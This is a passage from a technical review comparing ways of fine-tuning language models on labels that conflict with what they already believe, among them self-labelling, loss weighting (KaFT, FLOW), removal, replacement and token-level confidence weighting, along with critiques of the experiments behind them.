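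Some of the results are consistent with a model learning to reject its own first choice. On MMLU history questions, Mistral-7B scored 67.7 per cent after training on the harmonious history set and 29.4 per cent after training on the incompatible one. If its first choice was right about 68 per cent of the time, a model that always rejected that choice could score at most 32 per cent. But LLaMA-2-70B scored 71.3 per cent on the same test after incompatible training, against 82.4 per cent after harmonious training, so it can't have learned much of this habit.

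The models also made only about 12 to 60 updates, given a batch size of 256 and assuming the general instructions doubled each set. That isn't many for memorising hundreds of separate facts, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn Unknown examples slowly. A single rule that fits every example is much quicker to learn.

Mixing harmonious questions into both of the other sets, so that rejecting the first choice no longer helps, would show how much of the gap remains. This simple control would settle the matter, but Ren and colleagues didn't run it. Results from mixed datasets suggest that much of the gap would disappear. In Gekhman and colleagues' half-Known mixture, Unknown examples did little harm by the best stopping point, and Dang and colleagues found that keeping some known questions of the same type prevented most of the damage. In a normal fine-tuning set, the model already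 agrees with most labels, so the ones that conflict probably don't lower its score by 5 to 10 points.

A second confound is that the base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while the explanations for true answers came from GPT-3.5 or from MedMCQA. An explanation is much longer than the choice of an option, so most of the text in the self-aligning labels was in the model's own words. Some of the benefit may therefore come from familiar wording rather than belief. The comparison between the harmonious and incompatible sets avoids this problem because both used outside explanations, but those two sets contain different questions.

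### Mixtures, and whether consistency explains them

Ren and colleagues blended the incompatible and self-aligning sets in different proportions for their three smaller models, and a mixture most often performed best. The best proportion varied with the model and the subject. If only agreement with the model mattered, a set made entirely of self-labels should have beaten any mixture.

We would expect this if the incompatible set trains the model to reject its first choice, because even a modest share of self-labels makes that a losing strategy. The result may also be partly luck. The experiment produced 72 models, one for each of six proportions in every pairing of model and subject, and presumably four of the six were mixtures. If the proportion made no difference, a mixture would still do best two times in three. These results therefore don't establish an ideal percentage of self-labels.

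Ren and colleagues' own explanation is that fine-tuning works well when it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. For each test question, they ranked the options by the base model's probabilities and by the fine-tuned model's, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Across 96 fine-tuned models, they correlated average agreement with accuracy, controlling for the base model's accuracy.

They also measured how far the probabilities had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

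$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. In the table, "best" is the fine-tuned model with the highest average accuracy.

| Base model | Correlation of agreement with accuracy (three tests) | KL from base, best | KL, self-labels only | KL, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.78, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.56, 0.78, 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
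| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.27, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The correlations are strong for two models but weak and not statistically significant for LLaMA-2-7B, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.30. Even the strong correlations don't show that consistency causes accuracy. When the base model is mostly right, a fine-tuned model that agrees with it will be mostly right too, and one that training has damaged will disagree with it and score badly.

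The KL figures are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Self-labels moved both LLaMA models about twice as far from the base model as true labels did, yet the self-labelled models were more accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that pure self-labelling sharpens a smooth distribution, as happens when the label is always the model's most probable answer.

KL divergence and ranking can come apart completely. Suppose the base model gives four options 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.97, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. The divergence is 0.39, but the answer and the whole ranking are unchanged. If instead two options at 0.40 and 0.35 swap places, the divergence is only 0.007 and the answer is different. So the accuracy of the self-labelled models is compatible with a large KL divergence, as long as the ranking survives. The price is overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't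 measure. (Ren and colleagues also tried supplying the missing facts in the prompt, which a later section covers.)

### Long answers and hidden-state probes

A model's long answer can contain both true and false claims, so it can be filtered claim by claim before it replaces the original. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared human-written training text with model-written text, and also compared two ways of choosing which claims to keep. They worked with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-it on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

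For the model-written text, each model wrote ten answers per prompt. Another model split these answers into single claims, and a filter removed some of the claims. A third model then merged the rest into a paragraph, or wrote a refusal if none were left.

The external filter kept claims that the matching Wikipedia text supported. The internal filter was a hidden-state probe, the same kind of classifier that *Inside-Out* used. The model reads the prompt and one claim, and logistic regression turns the middle-layer vector at the claim's last token into a probability that the claim is true. For biographies, Newman and colleagues trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, using the external filter's results as training labels.

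Every version of a training answer had the same number of claims, because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. A control version kept randomly chosen claims from the model's text. The results below are for Mistral on biographies of 932 people it had not trained on.

| Training text | Claims supported (%) | Claims per answer | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1 |
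| Human-written | 54.9 | 10.1 | 27 |
| Human-written, filtered by probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32 |
| Model-written, random claims | 53.4 | 12.5 | 29 |
| Model-written, filtered by documents | 69.5 | 11.2 | 28 |
| Model-written, filtered by probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29 |

Model-written text filtered by the probe gave the best result for all three models in all three subjects, though its lead over document-filtered text ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points. It did so even though the documents supported only 64 to 86 per cent of its claims, compared with all of the claims in the document-filtered text.

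The random control shows that about half of Mistral's improvement, from 29.6 to 53.4 per cent, came from training on short answers and refusals, regardless of which claims were true. The model's own unfiltered text did no better here than human-written text. Across the nine pairings of model and subject, it did better in six and worse in three.

The gain in reliability came with a large loss of content. The untuned Mistral wrote roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. The best fine-tuned version wrote about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported claims, and declined to write three biographies in ten. Some of those it did write were nearly empty, such as "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Two people rated 100 of its biographies for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

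The probe may partly be detecting vagueness, although Newman and colleagues describe it as reading what the model believes. Claims that passed only the probe were shorter and vaguer than those that passed only the document filter. For example, "His mother remarried" passed the probe, while a claim naming Washington's birthplace passed only the document filter. Vague claims are more often true, so a probe trained to predict truth could come to favour them. If so, the fine-tuned model would learn to be vague.

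The benefit carried over between subjects, though not in every case. With the probe filter, Mistral scored 76.6 per cent on biographies after training on biographies, 68.6 per cent after training on plot summaries and 56.8 per cent after training on medical definitions. However, the version trained on plot summaries abstained on 44.5 per cent of biographies. Llama-2 trained on medical definitions gained nothing on plot summaries (46.4 per cent, against 47.4 before). Answer lengths were not matched between subjects, so part of the transfer may be a habit of giving short answers.

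The methods ranked differently on short answers. Mistral answered 68.3 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly before fine-tuning and 44.2 per cent after training on the true answers. After training on its own answers, it declined about a fifth of the questions and got 72.9 per cent of the rest right with the external filter, or 71.0 per cent with the probe. With the external filter, it answered about 59 per cent of all questions correctly and 22 per cent incorrectly, compared with 68 and 32 before fine-tuning, so it lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

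### Using the model's text only where facts matter

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies self-labelling to a general instruction set. In an initial pilot, Llama-2-7B wrote biographies with 39.1 per cent of claims supported, and a version that could look things up reached 55.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the plain model on the more accurate biographies lowered its score to 35.7 per cent, while fine-tuning it on its own biographies lowered the score to 37.9 per cent, a small difference.

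For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues took 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and used a model to sort them by whether they called for facts, as "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does but a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not. For the instructions that called for facts, they replaced the human answer with ten samples from the base model, Llama-2-70B, prompting it each time with five similar instructions and their answers. They kept the human answers to the other instructions.

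The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 44.7 per cent with human answers to 49.5 per cent with the model's own. Unsupported claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Newman and colleagues' models lost far more supported claims for each unsupported one they removed. Instruction-following didn't suffer, since a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers to the ordinary model's 51.2 per cent of the time. Replacing every answer, including the ones that needed no facts, lowered that figure to 48.1 per cent. On a third set of factual instructions, the share of supported claims didn't improve (54.2 per cent, against 54.4 with human answers). The base model, prompted with solved examples and never fine-tuned, still did best on biographies, with 53.1 per cent.

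When Becker and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B in 2026, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The share of supported claims was 34.0 rather than 36.0 per cent in biographies, and 73.0 rather than 76.6 per cent on a broader set of 500 people, places and things. They point out two flaws in the assumption that a model's own text contains only what it knows. The model may make things up as it writes, and some of what it consistently believes is false. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes up more and has more false beliefs than a 70-billion-parameter one, which may be why the method worked in 2024 but not in the retest.

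Becker and colleagues had the base model write long answers, removed the claims that Wikipedia didn't support, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest. Fine-tuning on these checked answers raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 42.3 per cent, though the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 3,663. For this model at least, UNIT_cut, which removes low-probability claims from the human answers, did better on both measures.

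### Keeping the model's answer only when it is correct

The safest form of self-labelling uses the model's answer only if it agrees with the label in substance. In *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) make three attempts for each example.

1. The model answers the question. If a judge finds the answer equivalent to the label, it becomes the new label.
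2. If not, the model sees the question and the label together and rewrites the label in its own words. If the judge accepts the rewrite, that becomes the label.
3. If the judge rejects both, the original label stays.

Replacing the reference answers with the model's own is meant to remove conflicts of wording. In one Python exercise, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned the reference solution a log-probability of −84 and its own equally correct solution −37. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pushed the model towards the reference solution for no benefit.

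The judge was a final-answer check for school mathematics, a set of test cases for Python, and a language model for questions about a passage of text. The first results column shows the untuned model's accuracy on the task, and the last two show the change in average score on four unrelated benchmarks.

| Task | Untuned (%) | Original labels (%) | Selective labels (%) | Other benchmarks, original | Other benchmarks, selective |
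|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 40.3 | 53.4 | 56.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| Python exercises | 22.2 | 32.8 | 39.4 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Reading questions | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | −5.8 | −2.5 |

Selective labels gave better results on every task and roughly halved the damage elsewhere. Between 30 and 66 per cent of the labels were the model's own answers, and another 26 to 42 per cent were rewrites. Rewriting every label without using the model's own answers gave results in between, except on the reading task, where it matched the selective method.

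Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, tested an earlier version of this method without the rewriting step. They trained Mistral to recognise when a document doesn't answer a question. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 4 on an unfamiliar dataset. The untuned model got 2.47, the model trained on the original labels got 1.83, and the model trained with Selective Self-Rehearsal got 2.78.

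Neither study has much on factual contradictions. When a model believes the answer is Belmopan and the label is Punta Gorda, the model's answer fails the check and the method still trains it on Punta Gorda, perhaps in more natural wording. This keeps the correction, which pure self-labelling would discard, but doesn't remove the conflict. In a related approach, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the label in the model's prompt and trains the model towards the probabilities it then produces.

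This method depends on the judge's accuracy. Humans agreed with the mathematics judge in about 96 per cent of 50 cases, but with the reading judge in only 86 per cent of 200. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes a false label. Because the model already assigns it a high probability, the error will not show up in the training loss.

### What repeated rounds do

Self-labelling once can entrench a mistake, and repeating it, with each round's model writing the labels for the next, gives the mistake more chances to spread. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), repetition also makes outputs less varied, sometimes after only a few rounds, as common patterns take up more of the data and rare ones fade.

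The five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, in which accuracy hardly changed, shows how the narrowing starts. The model's average entropy on its own answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats in four rounds. Most of this drop came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a common sampling setting that excludes the least probable tokens. This setting left only the most probable token available at 73 per cent of steps in the first round and 90 per cent after the fifth, so narrowing in one round caused more in the next.

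When Sumit and colleagues trained once on each answer and sampled without the cut-off, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 nats at the start to 0.296 four rounds later. This was a single run, but the zero-gradient argument implies the same result, and neither change requires extra compute.

Selecting the model's most confident answers seems to increase overconfidence. In another single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, and the model became more overconfident than it did with a random half. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same danger for facts, where a model that selects its own data can favour outputs that match its errors over true ones. It adds that self-generated data drift towards easy questions because the model keeps failing to produce usable answers to hard ones.

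Outside checks help if they cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's outputs share more wording. The score rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without any check, but was still only 0.35 in the fifth round with a check on the reasoning. Checking only the final answer let through solutions in which two errors cancelled out, and the model then learned the faulty arithmetic.

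Mixing true answers back in is the standard defence, but it has side effects. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, accuracy was about the same as without them, but the model became markedly underconfident. Adjusting the sampling temperature afterwards corrected most of the underconfidence.

### Checks that reveal the damage

Evaluations need more specific measurements. Average accuracy did not show the harm in Sumit and colleagues' experiment, and the percentage of supported claims can rise just because a model makes fewer claims.

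Checking a random sample of the replaced labels against the correct answers before training estimates the share of labels that self-labelling has made false. It is the only check here that can prevent the damage.

Entrenched mistakes can be detected by setting aside some questions on which the model held a contrary belief, sampling many answers to each before and after fine-tuning, and counting how often the right one appears. If the right answer is Punta Gorda and the model gave it in 30 of 100 samples before fine-tuning but only 2 afterwards, the mistake has become more entrenched, even though the model's most common answer was wrong both times. Another good measure is accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers, where Sumit and colleagues found the decline.

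Tracking the entropy of the model's outputs and how much wording they share can show whether they are becoming less varied. The training text can be measured the same way before training. For Llama-2 biographies, Newman and colleagues' measure of variety in four-word sequences was 24 per cent lower in the model-written, probe-filtered text than in the human-written text.

Evaluating long answers requires counting supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals, and comparing the results with those of a model trained on randomly shortened answers. Splitting the refusals by subject is also useful. Newman and colleagues warn that a model that knows less about some groups of people may learn to refuse more often when asked for their biographies, and an overall refusal rate would hide that.

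## Giving contradicting examples less weight, compared with removing and replacing them

Weighting keeps every example and its original label but multiplies the example's loss by a number w between 0 and 1:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\big(-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

A weight of 0 removes an example and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, so removal and ordinary fine-tuning are the two ends of one scale. With a weight in between, the model still learns from the contradicting label, but less than it would at full weight.

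Zhong and colleagues built KaFT on this idea, in what appears to be the only study that compares weighting, removal and replacement on the same data. Their conflict score had sorted the 10,178 MedQA training questions into four equal groups. They gave the "wrong" group a weight of 0.1 and the "might-wrong" group 0.5, and left the "might-right" and "right" groups at 1. They then trained four models for one epoch with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

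Suppose a batch contains one question from each group, with the made-up probabilities p below. The upward push on the label's logit is the weight times (1 − p).

| Group | Label's probability | Weight | Share of loss, before and after weighting (%) | Share of push, before and after weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 1 | 2 → 6 | 4 → 10 |
| Might-right | 0.60 | 1 | 9 → 30 | 18 → 41 |
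| Might-wrong | 0.25 | 0.5 | 23 → 41 | 34 → 39 |
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.1 | 66 → 23 | 44 → 10 |

Without weights, the wrong example supplies two thirds of the loss and has the largest effect on the model. Weighting reduces its influence to no more than that of the example the model already knows, and the example that might be right then has the largest effect.

### What each group teaches on its own

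Before choosing the weights, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned models on one group at a time. For LLaMA3-8B, they also sorted the MedQA test questions into the same four groups. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on | Wrong test questions | Might-wrong | Might-right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 28.9 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 25.1 |
| Might-wrong | 12.6 | 51.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Might-right | 5.7 | 48.4 | 88.1 | 99.7 |
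| Right | 7.6 | 47.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |

Training on the wrong group lowered the model's accuracy to about 25 per cent everywhere, which is what random guessing gives on four options. Zhong and colleagues point out that this model did best on the wrong test questions, but its score of 28.9 per cent on those 318 questions could be luck. Random guessing will also beat a model with firm false beliefs on questions chosen because that model gets them wrong. The result is therefore little evidence that the model learned the medicine.

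After training on its wrong group, Qwen1.5-7B did worse than guessing. Its score fell from 48.9 to 15.6 per cent on MedQA and from 62.8 to 14.7 per cent on the medical part of MMLU. A model that always rejected its original first choice and picked at random from the other three options would score 17.0 and 12.4 per cent. These figures are close enough to Qwen's to suggest that it learned to do this, as some of Ren and colleagues' models may have done. This helps only when nearly every training label contradicts the model, so the collapse is weak evidence of how much harm the same questions do when they make up a quarter of a larger set.

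Training on the might-right group gave the best average over six medical test sets for three of the four models, 0.6 to 1.1 points above the right group. The paper says this held for all four, but its full results show LLaMA3-3B scoring 0.9 points higher with the right group. Gekhman and colleagues found the same advantage for MaybeKnown facts over HighlyKnown ones. The might-wrong group had less consistent effects. Training on it alone left LLaMA3-8B about where it started but lowered Qwen's score by 7 points.

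Zhong and colleagues also tested adding some or all of the wrong group back to the other three. Mistral-7B averaged 48.2 per cent with none of it, 48.8 with a quarter of it (about 6 per cent of the dataset), and 46.6 with all of it. LLaMA3-3B averaged 47.0, 47.2 and 47.2, so only Mistral-7B clearly benefited from leaving some of the group out. The paper's full table swaps the two models' names, as its main results make clear.

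### The three options side by side

In the main comparison, removal dropped the "wrong" group, and replacement changed its labels to the model's own answers. Both left the other three groups unchanged. The scores below are average percentages over three English and three Chinese medical test sets.

| Model | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Removal | Replacement | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
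| Mistral-7B | 43.28 | 46.61 | 48.22 | 47.34 | 49.01 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.93 | 64.19 | 64.50 | 64.67 | 65.25 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.16 | 54.62 | 55.33 | 55.55 | 55.96 |
| LLaMA3-3B | 45.31 | 47.22 | 46.98 | 46.88 | 48.30 |

Weighting scored highest on every model, 1.1 to 2.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.1 points above the next best method. Removal and replacement performed about equally. Both scored slightly above ordinary fine-tuning on three models and below it on LLaMA3-3B.

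Removing or replacing the contradicting examples usually lowered scores on the MedQA test, which most resembles the training data, although the averages don't show this. Replacement scored below ordinary fine-tuning for all four models, by 0.5 to 4.2 points, and removal did so for three. Weighting scored above ordinary fine-tuning for two models and slightly below it for the other two.

### Other subjects and languages

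Two further experiments tested each method on history, engineering and law, with 250 questions per subject. In one, the models were trained on medicine. In the other, LLaMA3-8B was trained on one of the three subjects and then tested on all three.

| Model and training subject | Untuned | Ordinary | Removal | Replacement | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 47.07 | 51.73 | 52.00 | 50.13 | 54.00 |
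| LLaMA3-3B, medicine | 42.27 | 47.60 | 48.93 | 48.00 | 49.47 |
| LLaMA3-8B, history | 53.47 | 65.87 | 64.00 | 61.07 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA3-8B, engineering | 53.47 | 59.87 | 59.33 | 57.20 | 60.93 |
| LLaMA3-8B, law | 53.47 | 63.20 | 61.87 | 60.00 | 64.27 |

Replacement reduced Mistral's transfer from medicine by 1.6 points, but that is 12 questions out of 750 and could be chance. The last three rows are harder to attribute to chance. Replacement lowered LLaMA3-8B's scores by 2.7 to 4.8 points compared with the original labels, and removal lowered them by 0.5 to 1.9.

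These rows come close to the control that Ren and colleagues didn't run, because only a quarter of the questions had their labels replaced. The data came from the same collection they used, but the advantage they found for a model's own false answers shrank to less than a point in medicine and reversed in the other three subjects. Most of their effect probably depended on training sets made up entirely of contradictions.

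On medical questions in six languages, weighting again had the highest average score for all four models, but it beat removal by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. Replacement scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning for Mistral and LLaMA3-3B.

Zhong and colleagues also report that KaFT reduces hallucination, but their evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. They used HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up content. A model could get better at this while making up just as much itself. LLaMA3-8B's average score was 55.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 55.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.4 after fine-tuning with weighting. All of the gain over the untuned model came from dialogues. On question answering, the part closest to the training task, the weighted model scored 50.9 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

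### How much of the lead comes from the set-up

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The limited number of test questions gives each six-test average a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Two of the paper's tables also imply MedQA accuracies that differ by up to 3 points for what appear to be the same LLaMA3-8B models. Mistral's gain is large partly because of one test set, MedMCQA, on which ordinary fine-tuning scored 43.75 per cent and every other method scored about 50.

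Weighting also had an advantage in the comparison, because Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations of the two lower weights on Mistral and Qwen, but only one setting each for removal and replacement. They compared the nine combinations on the same six test sets that they used for the final ranking. The eight that lowered at least one weight averaged 48.4 per cent for Mistral and 64.7 for Qwen, only 0.2 points above removal.

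One combination of weights lowered only the wrong group's weight, to 0.1, and left the other three groups at 1, which makes it a fairer comparison with removal. It beat removal by 0.5 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Qwen. The rest of KaFT's lead over removal came from halving the weight of the might-wrong group, which removal left unchanged.

A variant with no tuned weights is better evidence for reweighting in general. It used each example's score as its weight, so if the model's answer to a question matched the label 30 times out of 100, that example got a weight of 0.3. This variant beat ordinary fine-tuning, removal and replacement for all four models. It scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than removal and 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the tuned weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it gave too little weight to the useful might-right group.

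Another problem is that each group is a quarter of the data, however many labels the model disagrees with. Untuned, LLaMA3-8B answered 60 per cent of MedQA test questions correctly and Qwen 49 per cent, so Qwen probably disagreed with many more of the training labels. Many of those contradictions must have ended up in its might-wrong group, which would explain why that group did so much damage on its own. Splitting LLaMA3-8B's data into eight groups instead of four raised its average by 0.2 points, but meant more weights to tune by hand.

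Replacement was at a disadvantage too, because each new label came from a single greedy answer to a single ordering of the options, which Zhong and colleagues suspect added noise. They already had 100 answers to every question, and using the most common answer after shuffling the options would have been a stronger version of the method.

Removal left about 7,630 questions, which reduced training from 636 updates to about 477. The comparison does not include a run on a random sample of the same size, which would separate the effect of using less data from the effect of removing contradictions.

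Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, did include a random sample of the same size. They had each model answer 49,000 free-text medical questions ten times, and a second model judged how many of the answers agreed with the reference. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct averaged 59.8 after training on 5,000 examples selected for agreement and also filtered for quality and variety. It averaged 58.9 when agreement was the only criterion, 57.7 after training on 5,000 random examples, and 56.4 after training on all 49,000. (These are means of five scores. The paper's own averages seem to divide the sum by six.) The gain from selecting for agreement therefore didn't come only from using fewer examples. But nearly all of it came from a test where the model reads a research abstract and from textual overlap with reference answers. On the combined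 results of MedQA and MedMCQA, which test medical knowledge directly, the selected examples were no better than random ones.

### Tests by other groups

No one seems to have repeated the full comparison, but a 2026 study of free-text questions comes close. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) has the model answer each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt each time, and uses another language model to mark the answers. If s is the share marked correct, the weight is

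$$w = \frac{5s + 1}{6}$$

An example that the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. In the MedQA data, Llama 3.2-3B got 67 per cent of the questions wrong all five times, and those questions kept about 41 per cent of the total weight. KaFT reduces the weight more, leaving its wrong group with less than 4 per cent.

Weighting raised average accuracy over three question sets from 38.0 to 39.2 per cent with Llama 3.2-3B, and from 39.8 to 41.2 per cent with Qwen 2.5-3B. It helped in five of the six pairings of model and dataset. Removing the examples Llama didn't already know gave lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval (29.5 against 31.0 per cent) and MedQA (17.2 against 20.4), but higher accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions (63.9 against 62.7). Llama never correctly answered 48 per cent of the training questions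 in HaluEval and 67 per cent of those in MedQA, but only 14 per cent of those in SciQ. So removal did worst where it discarded the most examples, as we would expect if those examples still taught the model something. The study didn't test replacement.

Its full method also adds an "I don't know" marker to the true answer when the model never got the question right. Llama attached the marker to 22 per cent of its correct MedQA answers with the weights, compared with 42 per cent without them. Part of this drop follows directly from the weighting, because the examples with the marker have the lowest weights. Adding the marker lowered Llama's average accuracy from 39.2 to 37.0 per cent, so the weights did not cause the full method's lower accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

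Weights can also come directly from the loss, with no sampled answers. In *FLOW*, the method of Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, the weight of an example with initial loss ℓ is

$$w = e^{-\ell/\tau}$$

where τ is the median loss over the dataset. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Computing all the weights takes one run of the untuned model over the data.

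Sanyal and colleagues trained two small models on 395,000 mathematics problems and checked what happened to their other abilities.

| Model and training | School mathematics (%) | MMLU (%) | Python exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, weighted | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untuned | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
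| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weighted | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

FLOW's weighting lowered the target-task score by about 1 point and prevented most of the forgetting elsewhere. The experiment didn't test factual contradictions, though, and a high loss can also come from facts the model doesn't know or from unfamiliar wording. That may not matter for preserving general abilities, but FLOW is a poor choice when the model most needs to learn the surprising examples.

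Some methods favour those examples. In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) select questions to which the model gives scattered answers and concentrate training on them. Across nine open models, they report results comparable to or better than training on all the data, with about half the annotation. This need not conflict with KaFT, whose wrong group consists largely of examples where the model consistently disagrees with the label. *KA2L* measures the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning, so it counts a consistent wrong answer as knowledge rather than selecting it for training. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also gives hard examples more weight, but adding that feature alone to another weighting method produced an accuracy of only 0.528, against 0.696 for the full method.

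The closest comparison for long answers is still by Becker and colleagues, who found that removing unknown claims worked but replacing whole answers didn't. When they repeated the removal on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent, and refusals rose from 3 to 120 out of 500. They didn't test weighting, and a single low weight for a whole answer would reduce the influence of its familiar claims as well as its unfamiliar ones.

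### Why weights may wear off

KaFT trained for one epoch, and its results may not hold for much longer runs. A weight of 0.1 makes the push towards a label ten times weaker, but the push reaches zero only when the model gives the label a probability of 1. With enough epochs, a model that can memorise its training set will fit the low-weight examples too.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that the effect of importance weights shrank as training went on in neural networks trained without regularisation (penalties or other limits on fitting the data). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same result in networks that tell cats from dogs. Early in training, giving one class more weight changed how often a network predicted it, but by about epoch 230, networks trained with very different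 class weights made nearly the same predictions.

Both studies used far more epochs than is usual when fine-tuning language models, so low weights probably still work over the one to three epochs used in KaFT and *What Models Know*. They might not in a run as long as Gekhman and colleagues' 50 epochs. Removal avoids this problem because the model never sees the contradicting examples and so can't memorise them. With weighting, it helps to track accuracy on the low-weight training examples separately, because a rise means the model has started to learn the contradicting labels despite their low weights.

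## Weighting individual tokens by the model's confidence

Giving a whole answer a single weight treats all its tokens alike, although usually only a few of them contradict what the model believes. Suppose the model is confident that the capital of Belize is Belmopan, but a label reads "The capital is Punta Gorda, a port in southern Belize". Only "Punta" contradicts the model's belief. "Gorda" is easy to predict after "Punta", and the words about the port may teach the model something it had no belief about.

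Weighting each answer by its probability also causes a problem when answers are long, because that probability is the product of all the token probabilities and quickly approaches zero. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried such weights on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *On the Generalization of SFT*. The model averaged 15.8 per cent on five mathematics tests, about the same as before fine-tuning (15.9). With a separate weight for each token, it averaged 31.6 per cent.

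Tokens can be improbable for different reasons. Diao and colleagues sorted the tokens in their data by probability and entropy. High-entropy tokens were mostly words such as "vary" and "depends", at points where a solution could reasonably continue in several ways. The confident conflicts, where both probability and entropy were low, were largely specific names (one was "Jayden"), rare technical terms and noise. A rule based on probabilities may therefore fail to distinguish a name in an invented word problem from a fact that the model has wrong.

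### From ordinary fine-tuning to trusting the model

Li and colleagues studied a family of losses with one adjustable exponent, α:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives the label's token. When α is close to 0, p^α is approximately 1 + α log p, so the loss becomes −log p, the ordinary NLL. At α = 1 the loss is 1 − p.

The push on the label's logit follows from the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(α−1), and the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

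$$\frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial z_y} = -p^\alpha(1-p)$$

The upward push on the label is therefore the NLL's push, 1 − p, multiplied by p^α. The downward pushes on rival tokens shrink by the same factor. The label's push is strongest at p = α/(1 + α), which is 0 for NLL, 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.91 for α = 10. A larger α shifts the training signal from tokens with low p to tokens with high p.

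Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues derived from reinforcement learning, is the case α = 1. The ordinary fine-tuning gradient has the same form as a reinforcement-learning gradient with a reward for reproducing the label. That reward is divided by the label's probability, so it is very large when the label is unlikely. DFT cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by p, treated as a constant during differentiation. The resulting push is p(1 − p), the same as for the loss 1 − p. The change takes one line of code.

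DFT also changes what the model converges to. Suppose that in some context the training data continue with one word 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, but the average of 1 − p, which DFT minimises, is lowest when the model gives the more common word a probability of 1. DFT therefore makes a model more decisive, whether or not the model also becomes more knowledgeable.

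### Disagreement and ignorance

A low p can mean that the model believes something else or that it has no idea. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), which Diao and colleagues designed to tell the two apart, multiplies each token's loss by a gate based on predictive entropy:

$$L_{EAFT} = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

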